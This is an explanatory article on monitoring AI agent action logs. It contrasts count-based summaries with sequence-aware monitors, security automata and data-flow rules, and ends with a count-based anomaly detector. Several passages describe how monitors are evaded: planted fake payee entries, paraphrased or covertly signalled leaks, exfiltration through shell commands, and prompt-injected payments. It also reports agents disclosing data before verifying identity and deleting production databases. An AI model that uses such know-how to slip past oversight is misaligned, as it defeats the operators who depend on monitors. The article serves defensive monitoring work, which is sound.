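# Order-invariant summaries of agent action logs: what monitors lose when they count actions and ignore their order

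## What an agent's log records and what a summary keeps

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to read files, run commands, search databases or send email. The model produces only text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) describes a loop in which the harness parses the model's output, runs the tool the model selected and appends the result to the model's next input, and the model then picks its next action.

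Agents repeat this loop many times. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents working on public GitHub projects, and the sessions that had a log averaged 45.6 tool calls. *TraceDance* (2026) gives averages of 52.4 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 22.2 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Few operators can read that much themselves, so they use monitors, which are programs that take in the log, or something computed from it, and report whether the agent misbehaved. An agent may misbehave because an attacker hid instructions in a web page it read, because the model misunderstood the task, or because it was pursuing some other goal.

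The simplest summary to give a monitor is a set of totals, such as the number of calls to each tool or the money spent. Totals stay the same when the same actions happen in a different order, and some sequences of actions are harmful only because of their order.

### Tool calls and traces

A tool call is one action of an agent, and a trace is the ordered record of all tool calls in one session. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a defence that intercepts tool calls, writes a trace as τ = (u, c₁, …, cₙ), where u is the user's prompt and each call cᵢ = (tᵢ, Aᵢ, rᵢ) contains the tool's name, the set of arguments the agent passed to it and the result it returned.

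Logs often record a single tool call as two entries. In the log format in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), one timestamped event holds the arguments before the tool runs, another holds the result, and a shared identifier links them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, lists much more that logs can hold, including delays, money spent, the agent's permissions, any reasoning the model wrote out, and the use of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

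Many systems follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, which separates some of this material from the trace almost at once. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), OpenTelemetry's conventions record each tool call as a "span", one timed step of a trace, and record token use and durations as metrics. Dashboards typically add up or average these metrics. The paper's system has five agents that each write a separate log, so anyone who wants the order of events across agents first has to join the logs.

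### Two sessions with the same totals

Suppose that an office assistant has four tools: read_file, send_email, write_note and delete_file. Here are two invented sessions.

| Session | Start | Tool | Arguments | Result | Time taken | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00:04 | send_email | outside address, 600 characters | sent | 0.6 s | 210 |
| A | 09:00:15 | read_file | payroll.csv | 84 rows | 0.1 s | 40 |
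| A | 09:00:22 | write_note | 200 characters | saved | 0.1 s | 90 |
| B | 14:30:02 | read_file | payroll.csv | 84 rows | 0.1 s | 40 |
| B | 14:30:13 | send_email | outside address, 600 characters | sent | 0.6 s | 210 |
| B | 14:30:20 | write_note | 200 characters | saved | 0.1 s | 90 |

The count vector of a trace lists how many times each kind of action occurs in it. With the tools in the order given above, sessions A and B both have the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). Their resource totals also match, at three calls, 0.8 seconds of tool time and 340 tokens written.

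Yet only B could have leaked the payroll, assuming the agent knew nothing about salaries when the session began, because the agent sent A's email before it opened the file. Checking whether B's email did contain salaries requires the text of the email or a record of data flow, meaning which later action used the information that an earlier action returned. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) also illustrates data theft with a read of sensitive data followed by an email.

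The count vector is the simplest order-invariant summary. A summary S is order-invariant if S(c₁, …, cₙ) is the same for every rearrangement of the calls. Sums, averages, maxima and the set of tools used are all order-invariant. Start times are not, because anyone who has them can sort the calls back into order. The three actions above can occur in six orders, all with the same count vector, and in three of those the agent reads the payroll before it sends the email.

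Order-invariant summaries can include more than counts. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting anomalies in groups of agents, computes the mean, minimum, maximum and spread of call durations and token use for each trace. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports an attempt to summarize content by turning each step into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the vectors. Detectors that used the average did poorly, which the paper attributes to averaging diluting one bad step among many good ones. This weakness is separate from the loss of order.

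Real totals sometimes give some evidence of the order. The token column above covers only what the model wrote. The model also processes the session history again before each step, so input grows as the session goes on. In a sample record from OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, input rises from 47 tokens to 97 between the model call that requests a weather lookup and the next. The payroll file enters the history one step earlier in session B than in A, so B's input total would be somewhat larger. With a small file, the difference would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between sessions.

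### Three kinds of monitor

A counting monitor receives the count vector, the resource totals or both, and compares them with a fixed limit or a learned pattern. It might flag any session with more than twenty emails, or one that downloads ten times the usual amount of data. It gives sessions A and B the same score, regardless of where the operator sets the limits or how much data it was trained on.

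A monitor is sequence-aware if its verdict can change when the same actions come in a different order. A simple version looks up n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive actions. For n = 2, session A contains email-then-read and read-then-note, while session B contains read-then-email and email-then-note, so a blocklist containing read-then-email flags only B. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, ChainWatch, which uses a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of unobserved stages behind the observed actions) and aligns the tool calls with six stages of a cyberattack.

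An LLM monitor is a language model that receives all or part of the trace as text and judges whether the agent misbehaved. It has access to the order of the actions and, if the log includes them, their arguments and results. Given the full record of session B, it could check the body of the email for salaries, which would not appear in a count vector or a list of tool names.

### Why anyone counts

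Reading an agent's log with an LLM takes a lot of time and computation. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured an LLM monitor that reasons about each action before judging it. One call took 33 seconds when run on its own, while the three agents under test took 5.8 to 30 seconds per turn. Even in the best case, the monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's turn. For agents built on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, it used 41 to 64 times as much. An operator can reduce the computation by batching calls or judging a whole session once, but updating a count takes only one addition.

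In the dataset that Richards and colleagues released, the step-by-step logs take up 63.0 gigabytes, or roughly 100 kilobytes per session. The table with one row per session takes up 243 megabytes, which is fewer than 400 bytes per session.

Privacy is another reason to limit what a log records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends logging a tool's name but makes arguments and results opt-in, warning that both may contain sensitive information. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash of the arguments and outputs as a compromise, since a hash can confirm a match without revealing the text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the tension between complete and minimal logs as an open problem. Outsiders often can't choose how much detail they see. Richards and colleagues, for example, mention a study in which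 Microsoft researchers analyzed 13.5 million agent conversations but published only aggregates.

Counts are also easy to explain. A manager with no training in statistics can check and act on a finding like "This agent sent 214 emails and normally sends three."

Most of these savings, however, come from dropping the content of the calls, and very little from dropping their order. A list of 46 tool names, at one byte each, takes 46 bytes. OpenTelemetry's default settings withhold arguments and results but keep the names and times of the calls, which are enough for an n-gram monitor. Cost and privacy are therefore strong reasons to prefer counts to an LLM monitor, but only weak reasons to prefer them to an ordered list of names. The main advantage of counts over the list is convenience, because every session becomes a row of the same length that standard statistical methods can use directly.

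### Four measures of a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores each of 100 sessions high, medium or low, and an investigation later establishes which sessions were harmful.

| Score | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 |
| Low | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

Suppose the monitor flags every trace with a high or medium score. Recall is the share of harmful traces it flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are harmful, 8 of 17, or 47%, and it falls as harmful traces become rarer. If the monitor flags only traces with high scores, recall drops to 60% and the false-positive rate to 3.3%, while precision rises to 67%.

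AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold the operator chooses. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table gives 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The harmful session scores higher in 684 of them and ties in 192, so the AUROC is (684 + 96) / 900, or 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5. A counting monitor always gives sessions A and B the same score, so on a test set made up entirely of pairs like A and B, its AUROC would average 0.5, however well it was tuned.

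A single AUROC figure can mislead in at least two ways. First, it averages over thresholds that no operator would use, so the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse one to deploy. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read a model's internal activity, describes a training change that lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold calibrated for 10% false positives, the same change raised recall from 78% to 81% and cut the actual false positive rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. A variant aimed at 5% false positives lost recall, so this kind of training does not always help. Second, AUROC depends on the mix of cases. In the tests of *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), leaks tended to come in earlier rounds than other calls, so a detector that only rated early rounds as risky scored well. The paper therefore compares calls only within the same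 scenario and round.

### After the session or before each action

A monitor can run after a session ends or while it is in progress. Zavrak's detector classifies only complete sessions, so it suits audits and investigations but cannot block an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews every tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones while the agent looks for another route. The older safeguard was human approval of each command, which Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

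Review after a coding session can still come in time, because faulty code does little damage before someone deploys it. Kainan and Hershman propose to examine the session's record when its output is about to be merged, released or deployed, and to refuse the change if the record is missing or fails the check. Such a review would come too late for an emailed payroll, which nobody can recall once it is sent.

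Checking counts during a session can also reveal the order of actions. The running count vector is (0, 0, 0, 0) just before session A's email and (1, 0, 0, 0) just before session B's. A rule that blocks email once the first number is above zero therefore stops B's email and lets A's through. This rule is sequence-aware by the definition above, although it stores only counts. Saving the running vector after every action preserves the whole order of the tool calls, because each vector differs from the previous one by a single action. The order is lost only if the operator keeps just the last vector. The blocking rule is still crude, because it would block every email sent after any file is read. The operator could count payroll reads as a separate kind of action, but the rule would still stop the lunch order.

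## Deciding whether a harm depends on order

Anyone choosing a monitor should first write the harm as a rule that classifies a trace as harmful or harmless. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, treat a security policy for agents this way, as a test that every sequence of tool calls and results either passes or fails. The next step is to rearrange the actions of a trace and apply the rule again. A monitor can work from counts if rearranging never changes the classification, and otherwise it needs more than counts.

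### Writing the harm as a rule

"The agent must not leak salaries" is too vague to test, because it does not specify what a leak looks like in the log. An operator could forbid all email to outside addresses, forbid such email once the agent has read the payroll file, or forbid any outside email that includes figures from that file. Sessions A and B both break the first rule. Only B breaks the second, and it breaks the third only if its email contained payroll figures. So whether order matters depends on the rule the operator picks. A rule that ignores order may be good enough if the agent has little reason to email outsiders.

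Ten different actions have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to check by hand, but it is enough to consider swaps of neighbouring actions. Repeated swaps can turn any order into any other, so if no such swap ever changes the verdict, no rearrangement does. An agent with four tools has only six pairs of different tools to consider. Under the rule against emailing after reading, only swapping read_file with send_email can change the verdict, so a monitor for this rule can ignore when the agent wrote its notes.

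The bad order also has to be possible. If a bank's transfer tool requires a code that only the login tool returns, no agent can complete a transfer before logging in, so a monitor doesn't need to check for that order. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) makes the general point that a program's environment may allow only some of the sequences one can write down.

Finally, the monitor needs access to every fact that the rule mentions. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Using it is appropriate if the user asked to refund someone, and theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox, so a monitor can't judge the call without the user's request. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that enforces a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original payment method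 or a gift card. The original payment method may not appear in any tool call or result, so the monitor looks it up in the shop's records. Some violations can only be found with more than one agent's trace. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial firm whose advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, so the monitor needs both traces to find the violation.

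### Four kinds of harm

Most rules that an operator might write for an agent fall into one of four kinds, or combine several.

| Kind of harm | Example of a rule | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action occurs | Never delete a production database | Counts |
| Too much of something occurs | Send at most 20 emails per session | Counts or resource totals |
| One action comes before another | Never open an order before confirming who the customer is | The order of the actions |
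| Information from one action reaches another | Never email payroll figures to an outsider | Order, arguments and results |

Similar divisions exist elsewhere. *The Patterns*, a catalogue of common ways to specify software behaviour, separates patterns about whether an event occurs from patterns about the relative order of events, but has no separate class for information that passes between events. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the table's divisions. Its survey of defences distinguishes checks on a single call, checks on the history of calls, and controls on where information may go.

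Forbidden actions are a practical concern. Tiffany and colleagues list cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. A count above zero reveals such an action if the log gives it its own category. If one tool deletes both test and production databases, a count of its calls doesn't separate harmless deletions from disastrous ones, so the operator has to split the category using the calls' arguments.

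Splitting is harder when the harm lies in the meaning of a text. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent sessions through a rule checker. On R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, rules about risky types of action flagged 23.6% of 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of 270 safe ones. The low recall came mostly from harms such as unsafe advice and leaked private details, which can't be detected from the type of action. A program could count these harms too, but only after the text had been read and labelled.

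Limits on amounts are simple when they cover a whole session. Kaptein and colleagues propose a risk score that rises with the number of steps and reaches its maximum at a limit the operator sets. Limits on rates need more information. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs and tested rules on them, including one that raises an alarm when an agent adjusts a physical device for the third time within six hours. Three adjustments in one hour and three spread over a day have the same counts and the same order, so only the times distinguish them.

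Kamath and colleagues take their example of an order rule from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera, and the shop's policy requires the agent to confirm her identity before doing anything else. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's output against written policies, immediately opened her order and disclosed its details. If it had confirmed her identity afterwards, its action counts would have matched those of an agent that followed the policy.

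The rule Kamath and colleagues wrote for this case uses the arguments and results of actions as well as their sequence. Before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it returned must own the order. A rule about sequence alone would pass an agent that confirmed one customer's identity and then opened another customer's order. Many real policies probably combine sequence and data flow in this way.

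### What counts can and cannot decide

A counting monitor cannot distinguish two traces that contain the same actions in different orders. Let c(τ) be the count vector of a trace τ. The monitor computes its verdict from c(τ) alone, so the verdict is g(c(τ)) for some function g. If τ is harmful and τ′ is a harmless reordering of it, then c(τ) = c(τ′), so g(c(τ)) = g(c(τ′)). The monitor must therefore either flag both traces, raising a false alarm on τ′, or flag neither and miss τ. A new threshold or more training data only changes g, so neither can prevent both errors.

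A collision is a pair of traces, one harmful and one harmless, that have the same summary. Sessions A and B collide under the rule against emailing after reading. The same proof works for any other order-invariant summary. The later section on measuring how much order adds covers how often collisions occur in real data.

Conversely, if every rearrangement of a trace gets the same verdict, we can define g(v) as the verdict on any trace with count vector v, because the choice of trace doesn't affect the result. Counts can therefore decide a rule about types of action exactly when rearranging the actions never changes the verdict.

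The limit also applies to machine learning. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that a function on sets of elements from a countable collection ignores order if and only if it can be written as ρ(Σφ(x)), which applies φ to each element, adds the results and applies ρ to the sum. A neural network that turns each tool call into a vector and adds the vectors has this form. It therefore gives A and B the same score, however large it is, unless the vectors include something like a start time.

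Computer scientists have studied the same limit in the theory of formal languages, where each type of action is a letter, a trace is a word, and a rule defines a language, which is a set of words. The count vector of a word is called its Parikh vector, after Rohit Parikh, who studied it in 1961. *Automata for the commutative closure of regular sets* (Becher, Lew Deveali and Mollo, 2025) calls it the commutative image and writes it as φ(w) = (|w|ₐ₁, …, |w|ₐₖ), where each entry is the number of times one letter occurs in w. *State Complexity Investigations on Commutative Languages* (Hoffmann, 2021) defines a language as commutative if any two words with the same letter counts are either both in it or both outside it. So a monitor can decide from counts alone whether a trace is harmful exactly when the harmful traces form a commutative language.

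Becher and colleagues also define the commutative closure of a language, which contains every rearrangement of every word in the language. If L is the set of harmful traces, its closure is the smallest set that a counting monitor can flag without missing any of L. For the rule against emailing after reading, the closure includes every session in which the agent both read the payroll and emailed an outsider. An operator who insists on catching every harmful session therefore has to accept session A as a false alarm.

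Counts can still prove some violations of an order rule. Suppose each transfer needs its own earlier approval. A session with three transfers and two approvals breaks the rule in any order, because at least one transfer had no approval of its own. A session with three of each may or may not break the rule, since the approvals may have come before or after the transfers. A counting monitor that flags every session with more transfers than approvals never raises a false alarm, but it misses sessions that have enough approvals when some of them came too late.

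Dropping the order can increase the memory needed to check a rule. For example, an agent might be required to alternate between opening a connection (a) and closing it (b), ending with a close. A monitor can enforce this by remembering only whether a connection is open. Becher and colleagues note that the commutative closure of these sequences is the set of all words with equal numbers of a and b. No machine with fixed memory can recognize that set, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

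### Security automata

A monitor can use order without storing the whole trace. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) uses security automata to model monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. A security automaton has a set of states, including one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and action. The automaton reads the actions one at a time, and if an action leads to no next state, the monitor stops the program.

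Schneider's first example, which forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, is almost the payroll rule. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In session A, the agent sends the email while the automaton is in "no file read", where sending is allowed. The agent then opens the payroll, which moves the automaton to "file read", where writing a note is also allowed. In session B, the agent reads the payroll first, so the automaton is already in "file read" when the agent tries to send the email. That state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the agent before the email goes out.

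This automaton needs one bit of memory, however long the session lasts. Kaptein and colleagues argue that most practical policies also need little memory. Their design keeps a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, whether a person has given approval and how many steps have passed. Each update takes constant time. They ran no experiments, but every example policy in their paper fits this design. A monitor that needs the order of actions therefore doesn't necessarily need to store or read everything the agent did. A later section covers how to write such automata or learn them from agent logs.

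A live monitor cannot enforce every rule about order. Schneider proved that monitoring can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens within a finite sequence of actions and no later action can undo it. A ban on sending after reading is a safety property. A rule that the agent must file an access report after every payroll read is not, because however long the agent delays, it might still file the report. A reviewer who gets the ordered log after the session ends can check this rule.

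The automaton also depends on the log's categories, as counting monitors do. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule holds only if the category "send" includes them all. An agent that can run shell commands can upload a file without calling send_email.

### A monitor that remembers only which actions occurred

Fong asked what a live monitor can enforce if it records which actions have occurred but not their order or number. Such a monitor, called a shallow history automaton, stores the set H of past actions. When the program attempts an action a, the automaton uses only H and a to decide whether to block the action or allow it. If it allows the action, it updates H to H ∪ {a}.

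Fong used a small policy to prove that these automata are weaker than security automata. The policy covers four events, a, b, c and d, and permits only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. If a and b are the arrivals of requests from Ann and Bob, and c and d are the agent's answers to Ann and Bob, the policy requires the agent to answer the requests in the order they arrived.

Suppose a shallow history automaton enforces this policy. It stores {a, b} after both ab and ba. In this state it must allow c, because abcd is permitted, and d, because badc is permitted. So it allows d after ab, which takes it to {a, b, d}. It is in the same state after bad, when it must allow c. The automaton therefore accepts abdc, in which Ann came first but Bob got the first answer. By the same reasoning, it accepts bacd. Since the policy forbids both, no shallow history automaton can enforce it. A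 security automaton can, because it may use different states for ab and ba.

The proof still works if the monitor stores running counts instead of a set, because each event occurs only once in these sequences and the counts after ab and ba are therefore equal. A live counter can use which actions came before the current one, but not the order in which they came.

That is still enough for several policies that organisations use. Fong shows that a shallow history automaton can enforce the following ones.

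- The Chinese Wall policy prevents conflicts of interest. Once a consultant, or a research agent, has opened the files of one bank, it may not open those of a competitor.
- One-out-of-k authorization sorts programs into classes by the access they need. A program that opens a network connection counts as a browser, and from then on it may not read the user's files.
- The low-water-mark policy gives every file and program a level of trustworthiness. Reading an untrustworthy file lowers the program's level, and a program may write only to files at or below its own level. An agent that has read an unknown web page could then no longer edit a production server's settings.
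- Assured pipelines require data to pass through a series of steps, such as removing names before publication.

By the rearrangement test, the Chinese Wall and one-out-of-k policies do not depend on order. Opening the files of two competing banks is a violation in either order, and so is combining network access with the user's files. A list of the actions that occurred is therefore enough to check these policies, even if the monitor first sees it after the session. The low-water-mark policy does depend on order. An agent violates it by editing the server's settings after reading the web page, but not by editing them beforehand. An assured pipeline also depends on order, since the names must be removed before the data is published.

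The payroll rule is the same kind of rule as the low-water-mark policy. Fong uses a rule of this form, that b is forbidden once a has occurred, as an example of what a shallow history automaton can enforce. The set works here as the running counts did in the earlier example. It is {read_file} before session B's email and empty before session A's, so the monitor blocks only B's. If nobody intervenes and an auditor checks the sets after both sessions, each is {read_file, send_email, write_note}. The live monitor stores the same kind of data as the auditor, but it can check the set when the email is about to be sent.

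An operator who has only the final set can use a rule about combinations, such as one that forbids any session from both reading the payroll and emailing an outsider. This is one-out-of-k authorization with two classes. It would catch session B and every session like it, but it would also raise a false alarm for every session like A.

To enforce some order rules, a monitor must delete actions from its stored set. Suppose that a coding agent may deploy its program only if it has run the tests since its last edit. The stored set is {edit, test} both after edit–test and after edit–test–edit, though the agent needs to test again in the second case. Counts don't solve the problem, because edit–edit–test and edit–test–edit both contain two edits and one test. The monitor can instead delete "test" from the set whenever the agent makes an edit. Fong shows that deleting actions in this way lets the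 automata enforce more policies, including pipelines whose steps repeat. Fong also proved that a security automaton can enforce some policies that these automata cannot, whatever they delete.

### Running totals and time windows

Fong's results depend on what counts as an action. If each event also carries its position in the session, session A becomes the set {(send_email, 1), (read_file, 2), (write_note, 3)}, which preserves the order. Fong notes that a shallow history automaton with such events can enforce every policy that a security automaton can enforce with events without positions.

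Running totals saved after every action, as described earlier, carry the same information as positions. With the tools in the order read_file, send_email, write_note and delete_file, the saved vectors are:

| After action | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

If we start from all zeros and subtract each vector from the next, we get (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) for session A, which means email, read, note. We could still recover the order if someone shuffled the saved vectors, because the entries of the vector after i actions always add up to i. The two sessions differ only in the first row of the table.

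Dashboards usually store totals per minute or per hour, which lies between these extremes. Such totals show the order of actions in different windows but not of actions in the same window. With ten-second windows that start on the full minute, each action in sessions A and B falls in its own window, so the whole order can be recovered. With twenty-second windows, the read and the email fall in the same window and the note falls in a later one. The totals then show that the note came last but not whether the read or the email came first, so the two sessions look the same again. A one-minute window contains the whole session, so its total doesn't show the order of any of the actions.

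Counting actions by time window can rule out most possible orders without showing whether a rule was broken. Twelve different actions can occur in 479,001,600 orders. If they fall into four windows of three, only 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 orders remain possible. But the payroll rule depends on whether the read came before the email, and the windows show this only if the two actions fall in different windows. In sessions A and B the actions are 11 seconds apart, so totals per minute would usually not show which came first. Hourly totals would work well for another rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested, which lets an agent export data only if someone gave consent in the previous 24 hours.

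Fixed windows can also hide a high rate. If an agent adjusts a device at 5:50, 5:55 and 6:05, it makes three adjustments in 15 minutes. Six-hour windows that start at midnight split these into two and one, so neither window reaches the limit of three. A monitor that checks rates should store the time of each adjustment, or at least of the last few.

### Following information from one action to another

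Even the complete order of tool names is sometimes not enough to detect a harm. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs from the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number, and the agent pays that account. In the attacked run, an email contains an instruction to pay a supposed difference for March, and the agent pays an account number that appears only in that email. Both runs call the same tools in the same order, so their counts and n-grams are identical. To tell them apart, a monitor has to compare the payee with the results of earlier calls.

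Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared as a sender or recipient in account data that the agent had already retrieved. On recorded banking runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o, this payee rule caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. A simpler rule that flags risky financial actions by type caught 79.2% of the attacks and flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. These false-positive rates are based on only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in the benchmark, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms on 700 harmless runs. It could not add any, because it flags a subset of what the simpler rule flags.

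Comparing arguments with results gives attackers a new target. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that looked like an entry in the account data and named the attacker as a known payee, the rule missed 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came from the answer to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines got past the new version, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat it. The new version also requires a log that links every result to its call, as Kainan and Hershman's format does with shared identifiers.

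Information often passes through several steps before it does harm. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) represents a session as a graph, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. In the paper's main example, an agent reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction, reads a sensitive internal file and tries to email an outsider. The paper's rule blocks any external message that depends, directly or through a chain of arrows, on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The same email would be acceptable if it depended only on a public document.

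The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. For example, one agent might read the payroll at 9:00, and another, which never received anything from the first, might email a customer at 9:01. A monitor that sorts events by time finds a read followed by an email, but the graph has no arrow between them. For a single agent, the graph may add little. The model processes its whole history before each action, so unless the monitor has more detailed information, every earlier result may have influenced the email. A cautious rule about influence then flags the same sessions as a rule about order, including sessions with harmless emails about lunch.

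Requiring stricter evidence of data flow, such as salary figures in the body of the email, avoids these false alarms but can miss a leak. The agent could paraphrase the figures. It could also agree with the recipient to send a harmless greeting only if a certain salary exceeds 100,000 dollars, so that the greeting reveals that it does. Schneider explains that inspecting a single run cannot settle such cases, because whether information flowed from the file to the email depends partly on what the agent would have sent had the file been different, and the log records only what happened. Monitors that claim to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule that is sufficient to prevent it, such as a ban on all outside email after the agent reads the payroll file.

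Before adopting a monitor that uses order or data flow, an operator should check that the logs contain the events its rules depend on. Kekatos and colleagues looked for explicit approvals in three collections of recorded sessions. They found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 in 483 STAC attacks and 2 in 571 R-Judge records, and none of the collections had real timestamps. Without approvals in the logs, a rule that every transfer needs an earlier approval flags every transfer, which a counter could do equally well. Approvals are missing because of how these benchmarks work. An AgentDojo run, for instance, contains only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before it changes a booking or an order, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions contained the user's permission before the change.

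## Building a monitor from counts and resource use

If a harm consists of doing too much of something, the simplest monitor is a counter with a fixed limit, such as 20 emails per session. Often nobody knows the right limit in advance, or the warning sign is an unusual mixture of actions. In either case, the operator can count the actions in sessions that went well and flag new sessions whose counts differ too much from those counts.

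*A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) divides intrusion detection systems into three parts. The first collects data, the second converts each unit of data into a list of numbers (a feature vector), and the third, a decision engine, evaluates the vector. In a counting monitor, the feature vector is the count vector, sometimes with resource totals added.

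### The procedure on a five-tool agent

Suppose the office assistant from the earlier examples gains a fifth tool, search_files. Its operator must choose an action vocabulary (the kinds of action to count) and a window (the stretch of activity that one count vector covers). Here the vocabulary is the five tool names and the window is one session. The operator then counts the actions in 200 trusted sessions, which somebody has checked or whose results turned out well. The numbers in this example are invented.

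| Tool | Trusted sessions that used it | Average uses per session | Standard deviation | Rarity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_files | 180 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| read_file | 190 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| write_note | 120 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| send_email | 60 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| delete_file | 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 3.91 |

Two extra searches are unremarkable, but two deletions are not, and plain counts treat them alike. The rarity weight corrects for this. It is the inverse document frequency, a formula from document search:

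wᵢ = ln(N / nᵢ)

N is the number of trusted sessions, and nᵢ is the number that contain action i. The weight is ln(200/4) = 3.91 for delete_file and ln(200/190) = 0.05 for read_file, so one deletion weighs as much as 76 file reads. An action that occurs in every trusted session has a weight of ln 1 = 0 and drops out of the calculation. The formula would divide by zero for an action that occurs in no trusted session, so the monitor needs a separate rule for new actions.

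To judge a new session, the monitor measures how far its counts xᵢ lie from the trusted averages μᵢ:

d = √( Σ (wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ))² )

The next table gives this distance for three new sessions under three choices of weight: 1 for every tool, the rarity weights, and 1 divided by each tool's standard deviation. The counts are in the same order as the tools above.

| Session | Counts | No weights | Rarity weights | Standard deviations |
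|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, ordinary | (4, 6, 2, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| D, two deletions | (3, 5, 1, 1, 2) | 2.1 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| E, 45 files read | (3, 45, 1, 1, 0) | 40.0 | 2.2 | 20.0 |
| Threshold | | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 |

Without weights, the monitor misses the deletions, because session D scores barely higher than the ordinary session C. With rarity weights, it catches the deletions but misses the bulk reading in session E, because reading is so common that 40 extra reads add very little to the score. Dividing by the standard deviation catches both. This is probably the better default for an operator who worries about volume, though it can be unstable for rare actions. If only one trusted session had contained a deletion, the standard deviation would be half as large and session D's score would double.

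Each threshold in the table is set so that 2 of the 200 trusted sessions exceed it, a false-positive rate of 1%. This method requires no examples of misbehaviour. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use it with a rate of 10% in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They also score each trusted session against a baseline that excludes that session. If the baseline included it, trusted sessions would look closer to the baseline than new ones will, and the threshold would be too low.

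Trusted sessions need to be free of attacks. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues warn that a detector may learn to treat an attack as normal if its training data contain similar attacks. A detector can also miss attacks if normal behaviour varies widely, because the threshold then has to be loose.

### Counting system calls

This method comes from intrusion detection. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. Liao and Vemuri's 2002 paper *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection* treated each system call as a word and each process (one run of a program) as a document. Earlier detectors had mostly stored short sequences of calls, with a separate database for every program. Counting calls let Liao and Vemuri put all programs into one collection.

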